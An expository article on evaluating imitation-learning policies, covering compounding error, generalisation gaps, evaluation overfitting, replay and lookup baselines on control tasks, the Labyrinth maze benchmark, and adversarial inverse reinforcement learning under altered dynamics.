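# Keeping demonstration settings and test settings apart in benchmarks for learning from demonstrations

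## Learning from demonstrations, and what training on the test set means here

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone performing it. A person might steer a robot arm by remote control through fifty repetitions of a chore, or drive a car while a computer logs the camera images and the steering angle. A learning algorithm then turns these recordings, called demonstrations, into a program that acts without the person. The method suits tasks that are easy to show but hard to specify. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the example of grasping with a robot hand, for which a numerical reward can be hard to design.

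Researchers test whether such a program has learned its task by letting it act and scoring the result. In many benchmarks, they do this in the same setting where the demonstrator worked. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) called this "training on the test set", which is a serious criticism in most of machine learning. How serious it is here depends on what the test consists of.

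The standard mathematical model of a task that unfolds over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states and a set of actions. A state includes everything about the world that affects what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of a robot and the objects around it. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that, once these two are known, earlier history does not change that probability. Each episode starts in a state drawn from a starting distribution and lasts a number of steps called the horizon. The model usually also includes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. In imitation learning, the learner never sees these rewards, though the evaluator may use them to measure performance.

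A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. A rollout is one episode in which the learned policy acts by itself, and a policy's score is an average over many rollouts, often the share that succeed. A setting is everything about the world in an episode that doesn't depend on what the learner does: layout, objects, appearance, physics and starting state. The demonstration setting is the setting, or narrow range of settings, in which the demonstrator made the recordings.

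Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to get a policy from demonstrations. The algorithm splits the recordings into pairs of an observation o and the action a that the demonstrator took on seeing it. It then trains a network to make those actions probable, by looking for the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(a | o) over all pairs. Each pair counts as a separate example, as a labelled photograph does for an image classifier, so the order of events is ignored. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes how this old method, scaled up with large collections of human demonstrations and generative networks, has produced the current generalist robot policies. Inverse reinforcement learning is less direct. It infers a reward function under which the demonstrations are near-optimal, then searches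 for a policy that earns a high reward.

### What a held-out test would be

In supervised learning, which is used to train image classifiers, a researcher splits the labelled examples in two, trains on one part and measures performance on the other. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that researchers usually assume both parts are drawn independently from the same distribution. Memorising the training photographs doesn't help a classifier on the held-out ones, so the held-out score is a reliable estimate of how it will do on further photographs of the same sort. If test examples leak into training, that estimate is no longer reliable.

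A cloning dataset allows the same split. One can, for example, set aside a tenth of the demonstrations and measure how closely the policy's actions match the demonstrator's on them. Lazzati and colleagues compute this kind of error, but they use it only to analyse how well a policy fits the data and decline to treat it as a proxy for task success. Their caution is justified because the held-out observations all come from episodes in which the demonstrator was in control, whereas a deployed policy's own actions help produce the observations it must respond to. Image classifiers do not have this problem, since mislabelling one photograph does not change the next.

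So the test that matters is the rollout, and it is much less obvious what holding something out would mean for a rollout. A rollout in the demonstration setting may start in exactly the same state as the demonstrations, but it may then pass through different states, and there may be no recorded actions for those states to compare with. In that sense, even a rollout in the same setting tests the policy on new inputs. People who defend testing in the demonstration setting can cite a good deal of theory.

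### Drift and compounding error

A cloned policy is never a perfect copy, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual account of how its errors compound. A small error moves the robot into a state that would be unlikely under the demonstrator. The policy must then act on an observation unlike those in its training data, and it errs again. For example, if a cloned driving policy strays half a metre towards the verge but the human driver never did, the recordings contain no example of steering back.

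Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Suppose that each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, that the horizon is T, and that the cloned policy departs from the demonstrator's action with probability ε, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Write J for the expected total cost of an episode. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

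The square comes from multiplying two bounds. Until the policy makes its first error, it visits only states that the demonstrator would also have visited, so ε applies, and the chance of a first error within T steps is at most Tε. After that error, ε gives no information because it describes only the demonstrator's states. In the worst case, the policy incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. The product of the two bounds is T²ε.

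For example, with ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a policy checked against held-out demonstrations would choose one wrong action in a thousand, or an average of 0.1 per episode, while the bound allows an extra cost of 10. If the task lasts 500 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 250, half the maximum possible.

This worst-case bound is tight in the sense that the extra cost grows with the square of the horizon in some problems, though it may be far from what happens in others. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example, due to Kääriäinen, of a program that learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item but at test time must work from its own previous prediction. At a one-step error rate of ε = 0.001, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps, where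 the one-step error rate alone would suggest 0.1.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learned policy acts for a while, the demonstrator supplies the right action for every state the policy reached, and the algorithm adds these state-action pairs to the data and retrains. This cycle repeats. Once a policy has error rate ε on the states it visits, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. In tasks where the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only linearly with T. The procedure needs a demonstrator on call, which is often expensive and sometimes impossible.

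Theorists have since qualified the quadratic law. Foster and colleagues proved that plain behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss given above also achieves linear growth, provided that the demonstrator is deterministic, the policy uses the same parameters at every time step, and the class of policies contains the demonstrator's. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with reward scaled to make episodes of different lengths comparable, longer episodes did not make the clone worse. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), by contrast, reports that cloning depends strongly on the horizon and DAgger less so. It suggests that misspecification, where no policy in the class matches the demonstrator, is a more fundamental cause than a shortage of data. Continuous actions, such as motor forces, seem to be the hard case. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data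 Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Simchowitz and colleagues have shown that no change to the learning procedure can avoid exponentially compounding errors when actions are continuous.

The problem is also practical. Nearly all large robot policies now predict a chunk of several future actions at once and carry out part or all of it before taking a new observation. Lazzati and colleagues compared such policies with ones that choose a single action at a time, and attribute part of the chunked policies' advantage to smaller compounding error. They needed rollouts to show that, on 90 simulated manipulation tasks, policies that choose one action per step from an observation several steps old could match or exceed the chunked policies' success rate.

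Same-setting testing is therefore defensible, because it exposes drift, which can ruin a policy whose error on held-out demonstrations looks negligible. But this defence is weaker when the test gives a policy less opportunity to drift. If the starting state never varies and the dynamics are deterministic, a program that ignores its observations and replays one successful demonstration will reach the demonstrator's final state every time.

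### The generalisation gap

Drift takes a policy to new states within one setting, but the colors of the objects, the positions of the walls and the friction of the floor stay the same. If a block is red in every episode, the score cannot depend on whether the policy responds to its color, its shape or neither. Two policies that behave alike in the demonstration setting will receive the same score there even if they would behave differently elsewhere, so telling them apart requires testing them in a different setting.

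Kirk and colleagues supply the notation for measuring the effect of such a change. They wrote for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, but the definitions need nothing except scores and so carry over. They treat a whole family of settings as one "contextual" Markov decision process. A context c, which may be a random seed or a list of parameters such as colours and camera angles, determines the setting and stays constant within an episode, and a distribution p(c) determines how often each context occurs. Let R(π, C) be the expected score of policy π averaged over a set C of contexts, weighted by p. The generalisation gap is then

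Gap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

In imitation learning, C_train contains the demonstration settings and C_test contains the test settings. (In supervised learning the subtraction is reversed, because lower loss is better.) Kirk and colleagues focus on the zero-shot case, in which the policy gets no data from the test settings and no further training in them.

If C_test and C_train are the same, the two terms are equal and the gap is 0 for every policy, as they note in a footnote. A benchmark that tests only in the demonstration setting therefore always has a gap of 0, which gives no information about what any policy learned.

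A zero gap can also mislead when the settings do differ. A policy that acts at random will probably do equally badly in the training and test settings. The test settings may happen to be easier than the training settings, and if the two sets are scored on different scales, the size of the gap means little. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using the gap to supplement the test score, for instance to choose between algorithms with similar test scores.

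### A red block and three policies

An invented example shows how much can go undetected when a benchmark uses only one setting. A robot with a gripper works on a square table that holds one red block. In every demonstration, the block starts at the middle of the near edge, and the demonstrator pushes it into the far left corner. A rollout scores 1 if the block ends in that corner and 0 otherwise. The dynamics are deterministic.

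Three learning algorithms could produce three different policies from these recordings. The replay policy issues the recorded motor commands in order, without using the camera. The red-chasing policy finds the red patch in the image, brings the gripper behind it and pushes it to the corner; when the image contains no red, the robot stays still. The block-moving policy finds the block by its outline, whatever its colour, and pushes it to the corner in the same way.

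An evaluator now adds two test variants, which are altered versions of the task with the same goal but no demonstrations. Each variant changes one property, called its axis of variation. In the position variant, the red block starts somewhere off the recorded path. In the colour variant, the block starts in its usual place but is blue. The last column of the table shows the generalisation gap with the two variants weighted equally.

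| Policy | Demonstration setting | Position changed | Colour changed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Red-chasing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Block-moving | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The three policies are indistinguishable in the demonstration setting. The replay policy's perfect score on the blue block is easy to misread. An evaluator who tried only the colour variant might conclude that this policy had learned to ignore colour, when in fact it ignores everything. Testing only the position variant would make the red-chasing policy look like a full success. If position and colour change together, both policies score 0, while the block-moving policy still scores 1. Averaging gives replay and red-chasing the same value in the gap column, even though they fail for opposite reasons.

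The red-chasing policy's score of zero also depends on the evaluator's decision that the goal stays the same in the test variant. Given the recordings, the demonstrator could have wanted red things in the corner, in which case leaving a blue block alone would be correct. Whether the low score counts as a failure of learning depends on whether the demonstrations, or anything else available to the learner, gave it grounds to prefer the intended goal.

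### Environment overfitting

Both gaps are 0.5 because the test gives equal weight to changes in colour and changes in position. If nine test episodes in ten changed the colour and one changed the position, the replay policy's gap would shrink to 0.1 and the red-chasing policy's would grow to 0.9. Experimenters therefore have to decide which settings a test should draw on, and how often. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, wanted them to make that decision openly.

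They start from the premise that an experiment on a standard benchmark has little value in itself and is supposed to represent performance over a wider range of conditions, the target distribution. They call it evaluation overfitting whenever an algorithm does well in the experiment but not over that range. The familiar kind is data overfitting, in which a learned function fits its training examples but fails on fresh data from the same source. In environment overfitting, the learning algorithm itself is so closely adapted to the evaluation environment that it does badly in other environments for which its designer intended it.

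The problem comes from algorithm designers, who need not be dishonest. A reinforcement-learning benchmark is usually a public simulator, which designers can run as often as they like while trying out learning rates and ways of representing the state. By the time of the official test, there may be little left to discover about the environment. *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2009) describes the extreme case. Researchers already know the optimal policy for Mountain Car, a textbook problem in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. A "learning algorithm" that always follows this policy would beat every competitor, although it cannot learn.

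Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting, which adapts an algorithm to the target distribution even if performance gets worse outside it, from overfitting, which adapts the algorithm to the evaluation even if performance gets worse on the target distribution. By this distinction, specialisation is not in itself a fault. The distinction also provides the clearest justification for testing imitation learning in the same setting as the demonstrations. If a robot will always work at one fixed station, with the same parts and lighting, the demonstration setting may be the whole target distribution, and a score obtained there would then measure the performance its owner needs.

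For all other cases, they proposed testing on environments drawn at random. A generalized environment is a pair G = (Θ, μ), where Θ is a set of Markov decision processes and μ is a probability distribution over them. Every trial uses a fresh draw. In the open version of the method, the designer knows G and may practise on as many draws as they like, but cannot know which ones the test will contain. In the secret version, the designer gets only a fixed set of tuning environments. This also guards against the risk that G is a poor guess at the target distribution, but it requires a trusted third party to keep G secret, so it suits one-off competitions better than comparisons over many years.

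Whiteson and colleagues tried the open version on three classic problems, Mountain Car, Acrobot and Puddle World, adding random noise to the effects of actions and random distortions to the observations. They wanted to know whether an algorithm benefits from learning the range of its observations for itself. For each of three families of agents, they compared 3,024 configurations on 25 sampled environments and ran the best on 100 others. The adaptive agents did significantly better than agents with one fixed range wide enough for every environment, and roughly as well as "cheater" agents that were given the correct range in advance. With a single environment, the designer could have found the range by experiment and built it in, so the adaptive method would have shown no advantage. Whiteson and colleagues concede that they designed the distribution to favour adaptation, so the experiment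 demonstrates the evaluation method but provides little evidence about the algorithm's merits.

They limited their proposal to agents that keep learning during the test. A cloned policy normally stops learning before the test begins, which introduces a kind of overfitting their account doesn't cover. The policy itself may depend on accidents of the demonstration setting, as the red-chasing policy does, even if its designer never tuned anything. Randomly drawn test settings can reveal both kinds of overfitting, as long as the draws reach beyond the demonstration setting and the designer does model selection (choosing among checkpoints, hyperparameters or methods) on different draws from those used for the final score. A single average over the draws would still not distinguish the replay policy from the red-chasing one. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to report results separately for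 each axis of variation.

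## Standard control tasks: when replaying the expert passes the test

Many imitation learning papers test their methods on a few simulated control tasks originally built for reinforcement learning. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth until it has the momentum to reach a flag on a hill. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a hinged pole upright. Other common tasks are Hopper, Walker-2D and HalfCheetah, in which a simulated body with one or two legs has to travel forward as fast as it can. Within each task, the body, the ground and the goal are the same in every episode, and only the starting state varies, slightly and at random.

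Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, measured how much the starting states vary, then tested two deliberately crude policies. Both scored about as well as the expert that supplied the demonstrations.

### How close the starting states are

For each task, they drew 100,000 starting states using a random seed not used for the demonstrations. They compared these states with the training data using the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. Their description is brief, but the reported figure appears to be the distance from a new start to its closest match in that data. They did this for both the Gym software library and DeepMind Control Suite versions of the tasks.

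| Task | Gym, total distance | Gym, average per number | DeepMind, total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0.0021 | 0.0010 | none |
| CartPole | 0.038 | 0.0095 | 0.093 |
| Hopper | 2.39 | 0.22 | 3.56 |
| Walker-2D | 5.40 | 0.32 | 8.35 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.59 | 0.74 | 12.34 |

Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that most test starts closely resemble the training data. The figures are hard to interpret by themselves, because the total mixes heights, angles and speeds, and the distance to the closest match shrinks as the demonstrator records more episodes. The Hopper value of 2.39 is also puzzling. According to Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, a documentation page from the organisation that maintains Gym's successor, each of the 11 numbers in the observation starts within 0.005 of a fixed value, so two starts can differ by at most 11 × 0.01 = 0.11 in total. The reported spread is only 0.009,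 so perhaps some constant offset entered the calculation.

The documented noise supports their conclusion better than the table does. The hopper always starts within half a centimetre of the same height, with each joint within about a third of a degree of the same angle. Starting states vary more in other tasks. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* lists a noise scale of 0.1, twenty times Hopper's, and *Mimicking Better by Matching the Approximate Action Distribution*, a 2023 paper that used both suites, describes DeepMind's starting states as varying much more than Gym's. In the table above, that holds for three of the four tasks the suites share.

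### Replay on MountainCar

The first crude policy was the replay policy from the block-pushing example. Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded one sequence of expert actions on MountainCar and replayed it unchanged in 100 new episodes. Its average reward was −104.87, above the usual threshold of −110 for solving the task.

Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* helps to explain why this works. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches the flag, so −104.87 means about 105 steps. The dynamics are deterministic, and the car always starts at rest, somewhere in a strip 0.2 wide on a track 1.8 long. A schedule of pushes that works from one point of the strip evidently works from the others too. An episode that fails runs to the limit of 200 steps, and if the reported spread of 0.86 is a standard deviation, it is too small for even one of the 100 episodes to have failed. (The paper gives −106.45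 as the score of the recorded episode. A single episode can only have a whole-number score, so this must be an average of some kind, and it would be rash to conclude that the replay beat the original.)

A policy that ignores every observation can pass the test, so passing is no evidence that a policy has learned to respond to the car's position or speed. The earlier argument for same-setting tests was that they expose drift, but the starting state here varies too little for drift to matter.

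The result is evidence against the test more than against the policies that researchers have trained on it. An ordinary cloned policy for MountainCar receives the position and speed but not the time step, so it can't replay a sequence by counting steps. It has to use its observations, but the score doesn't measure how well it would do so from a start outside the strip.

Gavenski and Rodrigues report a similar success on CartPole but give no figure for the replay. A figure would have been useful because an upright pole is unstable, so a small difference in its starting angle should grow when nothing corrects it.

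Independent evidence suggests that locomotion, too, needs less feedback than one might expect. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) drove the joints of simulated robots with simple fixed-rhythm oscillators and got respectable scores in five environments. But they chose the rhythms using prior knowledge and tuning, so this was not a replay of demonstrations.

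### Looking up the nearest state on Hopper

The second crude policy was a lookup policy. At each step on Hopper, it found the demonstrated state closest to the current one and copied the expert's action from that state. It scored 3,530, less than 0.2 per cent below the expert's 3,536.

The reward on Hopper is one point per step for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a very small penalty for effort. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, a score of about 3,530 means the hopper never fell and averaged about 2.5 metres per second. The lookup policy therefore did something harder than replay, because it chose each action from what it observed and stayed close enough to the expert's motion that its small errors didn't build up into a fall.

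Whether this result counts against Hopper as a benchmark depends on what the score is meant to measure. Hopper worked as a test for drift, because the lookup policy could have drifted and didn't. But the score doesn't show that a method has learned how to hop in general, since a stored table of the expert's states and actions does equally well, and a neural network with the same score may have learned no more than the table contains. The experiment also doesn't show that lookup fails to generalise. Copying the nearest example is a respectable learning method, and this test doesn't measure how far from the recorded states it would keep working.

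Hopping is repetitive, which probably helps. After the first few hops, the body passes through nearly the same states repeatedly, so a modest set of recordings can cover them densely. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues more generally that the benchmarks common in the imitation literature fall in an "easy" regime, where the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy and training can drive the error to zero. Plain behavioural cloning then solves them, and the compounding errors that a rollout is supposed to expose hardly arise.

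### What happens when the starts are wider

The next step is to start the body in a different state. The evidence here comes from reinforcement learning, where policies practise in the narrow setting instead of copying demonstrations from it. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, found that policies trained from Gym's narrow range of starting states performed well only near the states they usually visited. In simulation, the walker walked very well from an upright start, but a small push made it fall and it could not get up. The swimmer could not turn once its heading had changed. The paper also reports that a linear policy, which computes each motor command as a weighted sum of the observations, was competitive with neural networks on most of the standard tasks.

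Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, measured the effect in another simulator, PyBullet. They widened the range of starting joint angles in stages, up to the full range each joint allows. A policy may score badly on a wider range only because the task is harder, so they also trained policies on the wider ranges for comparison.

| Body and test start | Trained on narrow starts | Trained on the same wide starts |
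|---|---|---|
| Walker2D, 30% of joint range | 644 | 2,359 |
| Walker2D, full range | 10 | 585 |
| Ant, full range | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| HalfCheetah, full range | 2,118 | 2,002 |

Walker2D scored 2,459 with narrow starts in both training and testing. The score of 2,359 shows that the task is barely harder at 30 per cent of the range, so nearly all of the fall to 644 comes from the narrow training. At the full range, much of the fall comes from the difficulty of the starts themselves. HalfCheetah lost nothing by training narrowly. Reda and colleagues attribute this to its stability, since after dropping to the ground it soon settles into similar states wherever it began. A seemingly large change in starting state may therefore test very little, depending on the body.

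### Labyrinth

Gavenski and Rodrigues created Labyrinth, a set of small grid mazes, to make the difference between training and test both large and easy to control. The agent moves one tile up, down, left or right at a time, and a move into a wall uses up a step without moving it. In the standard version, the agent sees an image of the whole maze with the start, the goal and its own position marked. Other versions hide distant walls, add a key and a door, or put breakable ice on one of the routes.

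The software stores each maze as a graph, with tiles as nodes and open passages as edges. It computes a hash, a short code that identifies the wall structure, and rejects any new maze whose structure it has already used, so no structure can appear in more than one of the training, validation and test splits. The software can also use the graph to work out the best action from every tile, which is practically impossible for Hopper. An experimenter can change only the walls, only the start, or only the start and goal.

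Hashing ensures that the walls differ, but two different mazes can still have the same solution. In the standard dataset, every demonstration runs from the lower left corner to the upper right. On a 3×3 grid, only six routes connect these corners in the minimum four moves, so a test maze will often share its solution with a training maze. A 5×5 grid has 70 routes of eight moves, as well as longer ones, so remembering routes helps much less.

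Gavenski and Rodrigues trained six methods on 100 mazes of size 5×5. Two of them, behavioural cloning and DAgger, appeared earlier. GAIL trains a second network to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and rewards the learner when that network classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. SQIL uses reinforcement learning and rewards the learner for acting as the demonstrator did. BCO and IUPE learn from the demonstrated states alone, so they must infer the actions. Methods that practise during training could do so only in the training mazes. The table gives the percentage of mazes in which the agent reached the goal, with the generalisation gap added.

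| Method | Training | Validation | Test | Gap (training − test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 37 | 6 | 2 | 35 |
| DAgger | 57 | 5 | 4 | 53 |
| GAIL | 61 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| BCO | 70 | 2 | 3 | 67 |
| SQIL | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| IUPE | 75 | 21 | 5 | 70 |
| Cloning, ten times longer training | 100 | 41 | 34 | 66 |
| Cloning, stronger network | 100 | 56 | 53 | 47 |

The first six rows are runs that trained a small image network for 1,000 passes through the data. The last two are follow-up runs. One trained the same network for 10,000 passes, and the other replaced it with ResNet-18, a deeper standard image network.

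### Underfitting and overfitting

These results only partly support Gavenski and Rodrigues's view that existing methods struggle to generalise. A test score of 2 per cent can come from overfitting or from underfitting, in which a policy does badly even in the training settings. The cloned policy failed in 63 of the 100 mazes for which it had been shown the solution, so its failure in new ones is unsurprising. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, advises researchers to consider training choices and data coverage, among other causes, before blaming supervised learning itself for a failure of imitation.

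In the follow-up runs, longer training with the same demonstrations and network raised cloning's test score from 2 to 34 per cent. About a third of its original failures in the test mazes therefore came from stopping training too early. The other five methods were not rerun with longer training, so their low test scores are weak evidence of what they could do.

The gap column is misleading in two cases. SQIL has by far the smallest gap but never solved a test maze. Longer training made the cloned policy far better on new mazes, yet its gap nearly doubled, from 35 to 66 points, because its training score rose even more. The gap reflects failure to generalise alone only once the training score reaches its ceiling, as in the last two rows. Even the best policy failed to generalise fully, solving every training maze but missing 47 of the 100 new ones.

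The results on the smaller mazes are another reason for caution. On the 3×3 grid, behavioural cloning solved 53 per cent of the training mazes and 66 per cent of the test mazes, and on the 4×4 grid IUPE went from 50 to 68 per cent. Mazes are not easier because they are unseen. Each 3×3 split has only 32 mazes, so the difference for behavioural cloning amounts to four mazes and could easily be luck. Chance is a less convincing explanation for IUPE's results on the 5×5 grid, where it solved 21 per cent of the validation mazes but 5 per cent of the test mazes. The paper takes this as a sign that IUPE had not learned to navigate, but that would not explain why it did better on one set of new mazes than on the other. If the checkpoint was chosen by its validation score, that selection could account for part of the difference.

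It is less clear what the improved cloned policy learned. Gavenski and Rodrigues argue that longer training and a better network helped it recognise the right features for choosing each action, but that it still had not learned the underlying task of navigating. They have some evidence that the policies match local patterns. When they looked up the training images the networks treated as most similar to a new one, the agent was often in a different position but the walls around it looked alike.

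Still, a policy that solves 53 of 100 mazes with walls it has never seen has learned something that carries over, and the jump from 34 to 53 per cent with a different image network suggests that part of the earlier trouble was in seeing the walls rather than planning a route. Comparing the policy with one that ignores the walls would help settle whether it navigates, but Gavenski and Rodrigues report no such baseline. An agent that moves up or right at random, for instance, loses only time when it hits a wall, so it might reach the upper right corner fairly often. Because the best actions in Labyrinth are known, one could also check whether the policy errs mainly at junctions, where it has to look further ahead, or equally often in corridors.

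They did test the original six policies on altered starts and goals. With only the start moved, success on the 5×5 grid was slightly higher than in training for every method, reaching 80 per cent for IUPE. With both start and goal moved, all six scored zero. In every demonstration the goal was in the upper right corner, so the recordings fit "go to the upper right" as well as they fit "go to the marked tile". The paper treats the zero scores as a failure to reason about goals, but nothing in the demonstrations could have corrected a learner that chose the first reading.

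## The disabled ant and the altered maze: testing a learned reward under changed physics

In Labyrinth, one can only guess from a policy's failures which goal it learned from the demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning makes the goal explicit as a reward function, which an agent can then use to learn by trial and error, in the demonstration setting or elsewhere. Researchers hope the goal will carry over to places where the demonstrated movements no longer work.

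A common version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the demonstrator usually but not always takes the better course. With deterministic dynamics, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(R), where R is its total reward, and the algorithm looks for the reward function that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because a reward of zero everywhere makes every demonstration optimal, as Gleave and Habryka (2018) point out in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

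Researchers test a learned reward by training a new policy on it and scoring that policy with the true reward, which they know but hide from the learner. This test is weak in the demonstration setting, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour there.

### Reward shaping

Designers of reinforcement-learning systems often give an agent extra reward to speed up its training, for instance for getting closer to a goal. This is called shaping, and it can go wrong. An agent that earns a bonus for each step towards the goal, and pays nothing for steps away from it, may do best by going back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of addition never changes which policy is best. It uses a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state:

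r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is the next state. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The proof sums the extra terms, which contribute γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ) to the discounted total at step t. The first part of each contribution cancels the second part of the next, so in an endless episode with bounded potentials, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions don't affect the starting state s₀, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that without further knowledge of the decision process, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

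The theorem is an obstacle for inverse reinforcement learning because demonstrations show only how an optimal agent behaves, and an agent that is optimal for r behaves just like one that is optimal for r̂. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that more demonstrations can't remove this ambiguity as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that demonstrations also don't determine the reward for anything the demonstrator has no chance of doing.

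### A three-state example

The ambiguity does no harm until the dynamics change. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives a small example. An agent starts in state S. Action a takes it to state A, action b takes it to state B, and the only move from either is back to S. Returning from A earns +1, returning from B earns −1, and leaving S earns 0, so the best policy always chooses a.

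With potentials Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1, and γ = 1 for simplicity, shaping moves each reward one step earlier.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave S by action a | 0 | +1 |
| Leave S by action b | 0 | −1 |
| Return from A | +1 | 0 |
| Return from B | −1 | 0 |

A round trip has the same total in both columns, so both rewards lead to the same policy, and no test in this setting can tell them apart. Now suppose the two actions swap effects, so that a leads to B and b leads to A. A learner that stored the right-hand column still gives +1 for action a, so a new policy trained on that reward will choose a every time, visit B and lose a point of true reward on each trip.

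The reward of +1 for action a combined the fact that A is a good place with the fact that a led there under the old dynamics. If the learned reward had instead applied the shaping formula to the state the agent actually reached, action a would now receive Φ(B) − Φ(S) = −1, action b would receive +1, and the new policy would choose correctly. This follows from Ng and colleagues' theorem, which holds for any dynamics. The harm comes from attaching the next state's potential to the action that used to lead there. A neural network that receives the state, the action and the next state could learn either version, because under deterministic dynamics the state and action already determine the next state. The demonstrations don't favor the version that transfers.

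Fu and colleagues state a theorem that a reward which works under all dynamics must depend on the state alone. As worded, the theorem is too strong, because a shaped reward that depends on the actual next state also works under all dynamics. The example in their proof covers only rewards that depend on the state and the action.

### Learning a reward from states alone

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), resembles GAIL from the Labyrinth experiments, but its second network has a special form. That network estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as

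D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where π is the current policy and f is a learned function. Training alternates between improving D and updating the policy with log D − log(1 − D) as its reward. When the policy matches the demonstrator, D can do no better than ½ everywhere, so f must equal log π(a | s).

This f is a valid reward in the demonstration setting, but it rewards the agent for doing what the demonstrator would have done there, so it is a cloned policy written as a reward. It also equals the true reward shaped with the value function V(s) as the potential, where V(s) is the total reward an optimal agent can expect from state s onwards.

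To separate the two parts, Fu and colleagues restrict f to the form

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g depends only on the current state, so it can't reward one action over another, and h can absorb the shaping. After training, the experimenter keeps g as the learned reward and discards h. In a toy test on randomly generated decision processes with 16 states and 4 actions, g recovered the true reward up to a constant, while a version that also took the action as input learned a shaped reward.

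The guarantee that g equals the true reward plus a constant requires deterministic dynamics and training that finds the optimal f. The true reward must also depend on the state alone, which excludes a penalty for effort like the one in Hopper. Finally, the states must meet a condition that Fu and colleagues call decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and decomposability requires every pair of states to be linked, either directly or through a chain of other linked states.

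The three-state example fails this last condition. S links A to B, but no state leads to both S and A, so even a state-only reward is ambiguous. Adding 5 to the reward at S and subtracting 5 at both A and B would leave the total for every round trip unchanged. If the agent later gained the ability to stay at S, it would remain there, collecting 5 points per step, though the true reward there is 0. Letting the demonstrator stay put in every state would have satisfied the condition and exposed the difference. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives an exact condition that also covers random dynamics. A state-only reward is fixed up to a constant if and only if only constant potentials Φ make Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] the same for every action in each state, where E[Φ(s′)] is the expected potential of the next state.

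### The wall and the legs

Fu and colleagues tested the method on two altered tasks. In the first, a point must reach a target in a small maze by going round a wall, with the opening on the left during training and on the right in the test. The second uses a simulated four-legged "ant" that runs forwards. For the test, they disabled and shrank its two front legs, so the old gait no longer works. In both tasks, the demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward.

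For each learned reward, the researchers trained a new policy in the altered setting. One baseline was GAN-GCL, a related method that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps. The other was GAIL, which aims to recover the demonstrator's policy and doesn't produce a usable reward, so they transferred its finished policy unchanged. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the score of a policy trained on the true reward in the altered setting. All scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

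| Method | What the reward reads | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL | No reward, policy transferred | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

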